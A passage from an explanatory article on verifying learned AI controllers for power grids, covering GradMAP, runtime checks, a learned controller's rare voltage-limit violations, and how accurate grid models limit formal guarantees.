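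A learned controller is harder to check than a plan, because the proof has to cover every situation the controller might face. In GradMAP, that would mean all combinations of weather, demand and battery charge for 1,000 neural networks at once. Ammann concedes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and suggests that AI systems learn certificates such as the function $V$ instead.

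Another option is to check the agents' decisions every 15 minutes, just before they take effect. This is a much smaller task, but a central computer would first have to collect all 1,000 decisions, and SAGEflex aimed to avoid such communication. Fixed limits for each home would avoid it but waste capacity. If a feeder can accept 2 MW of exports, each of 1,000 homes gets a 2 kW limit. On a day when only 400 homes have power to spare, they can export just 0.8 MW.

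It is also unclear how often energy problems are too complex for a solver. Elsaadany and Almassalkhi's method handles large numbers of air conditioners by optimizing shares of the fleet. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) compares a learned grid controller with a conventional optimizer, which GradMAP does not do. The learned controller performed almost as well as the optimizer, but it violated the voltage limits in 0.05% of test cases, by at most 0.4% of normal voltage. With a decision every 15 minutes, that would be about one violation every three weeks.

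The comparison put the learned controller at some disadvantage, because the optimizer had access to internal details of the grid that the controller had to infer. Learning may have an advantage on a real grid, where the data a solver needs may not be available in one place.

A few researchers have combined learning with guarantees without using temporal logic. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of methods for choosing which lines in a network to connect, describes a system by Haider and colleagues that learns to choose the connections and the generators' output jointly. The system certifies that the safety-critical constraints can be satisfied. The review also covers a language model trained to propose network configurations directly. Together, the two systems come close to what supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have in mind, with ordinary grid constraints as the specification.

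### Where the model comes from

Skeptics can reply that a solver already returns a plan that satisfies its constraints, so the hard part is building a model that matches the real system. Preparation and modeling took 149 of the Berkeley trial's 239 person-days, which supports this view.

But supporters can argue that AI could do this work too. Dalrymple's original plan included AI systems that would extract physical data from spreadsheets, drawings and scientific papers, turn the data into models and correct the models as measurements came in. Halving the 149 days in Berkeley would save about five times as much labor as halving the software work. No published energy project from the programme has tested this yet. GradMAP assumes that the operator already has an accurate model of the feeder, and it uses such a model for both training and testing.

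A verifier can't supply facts that are missing from the model. If 50 homes on a feeder installed solar panels without telling the operator, a proof that the voltage stays below 1.05 would still be valid for the old model, but the real voltage might exceed that limit every sunny afternoon. Only the kind of monitoring that Dalrymple calls for would reveal the problem, and an operator could add it without waiting for AI-written proofs.
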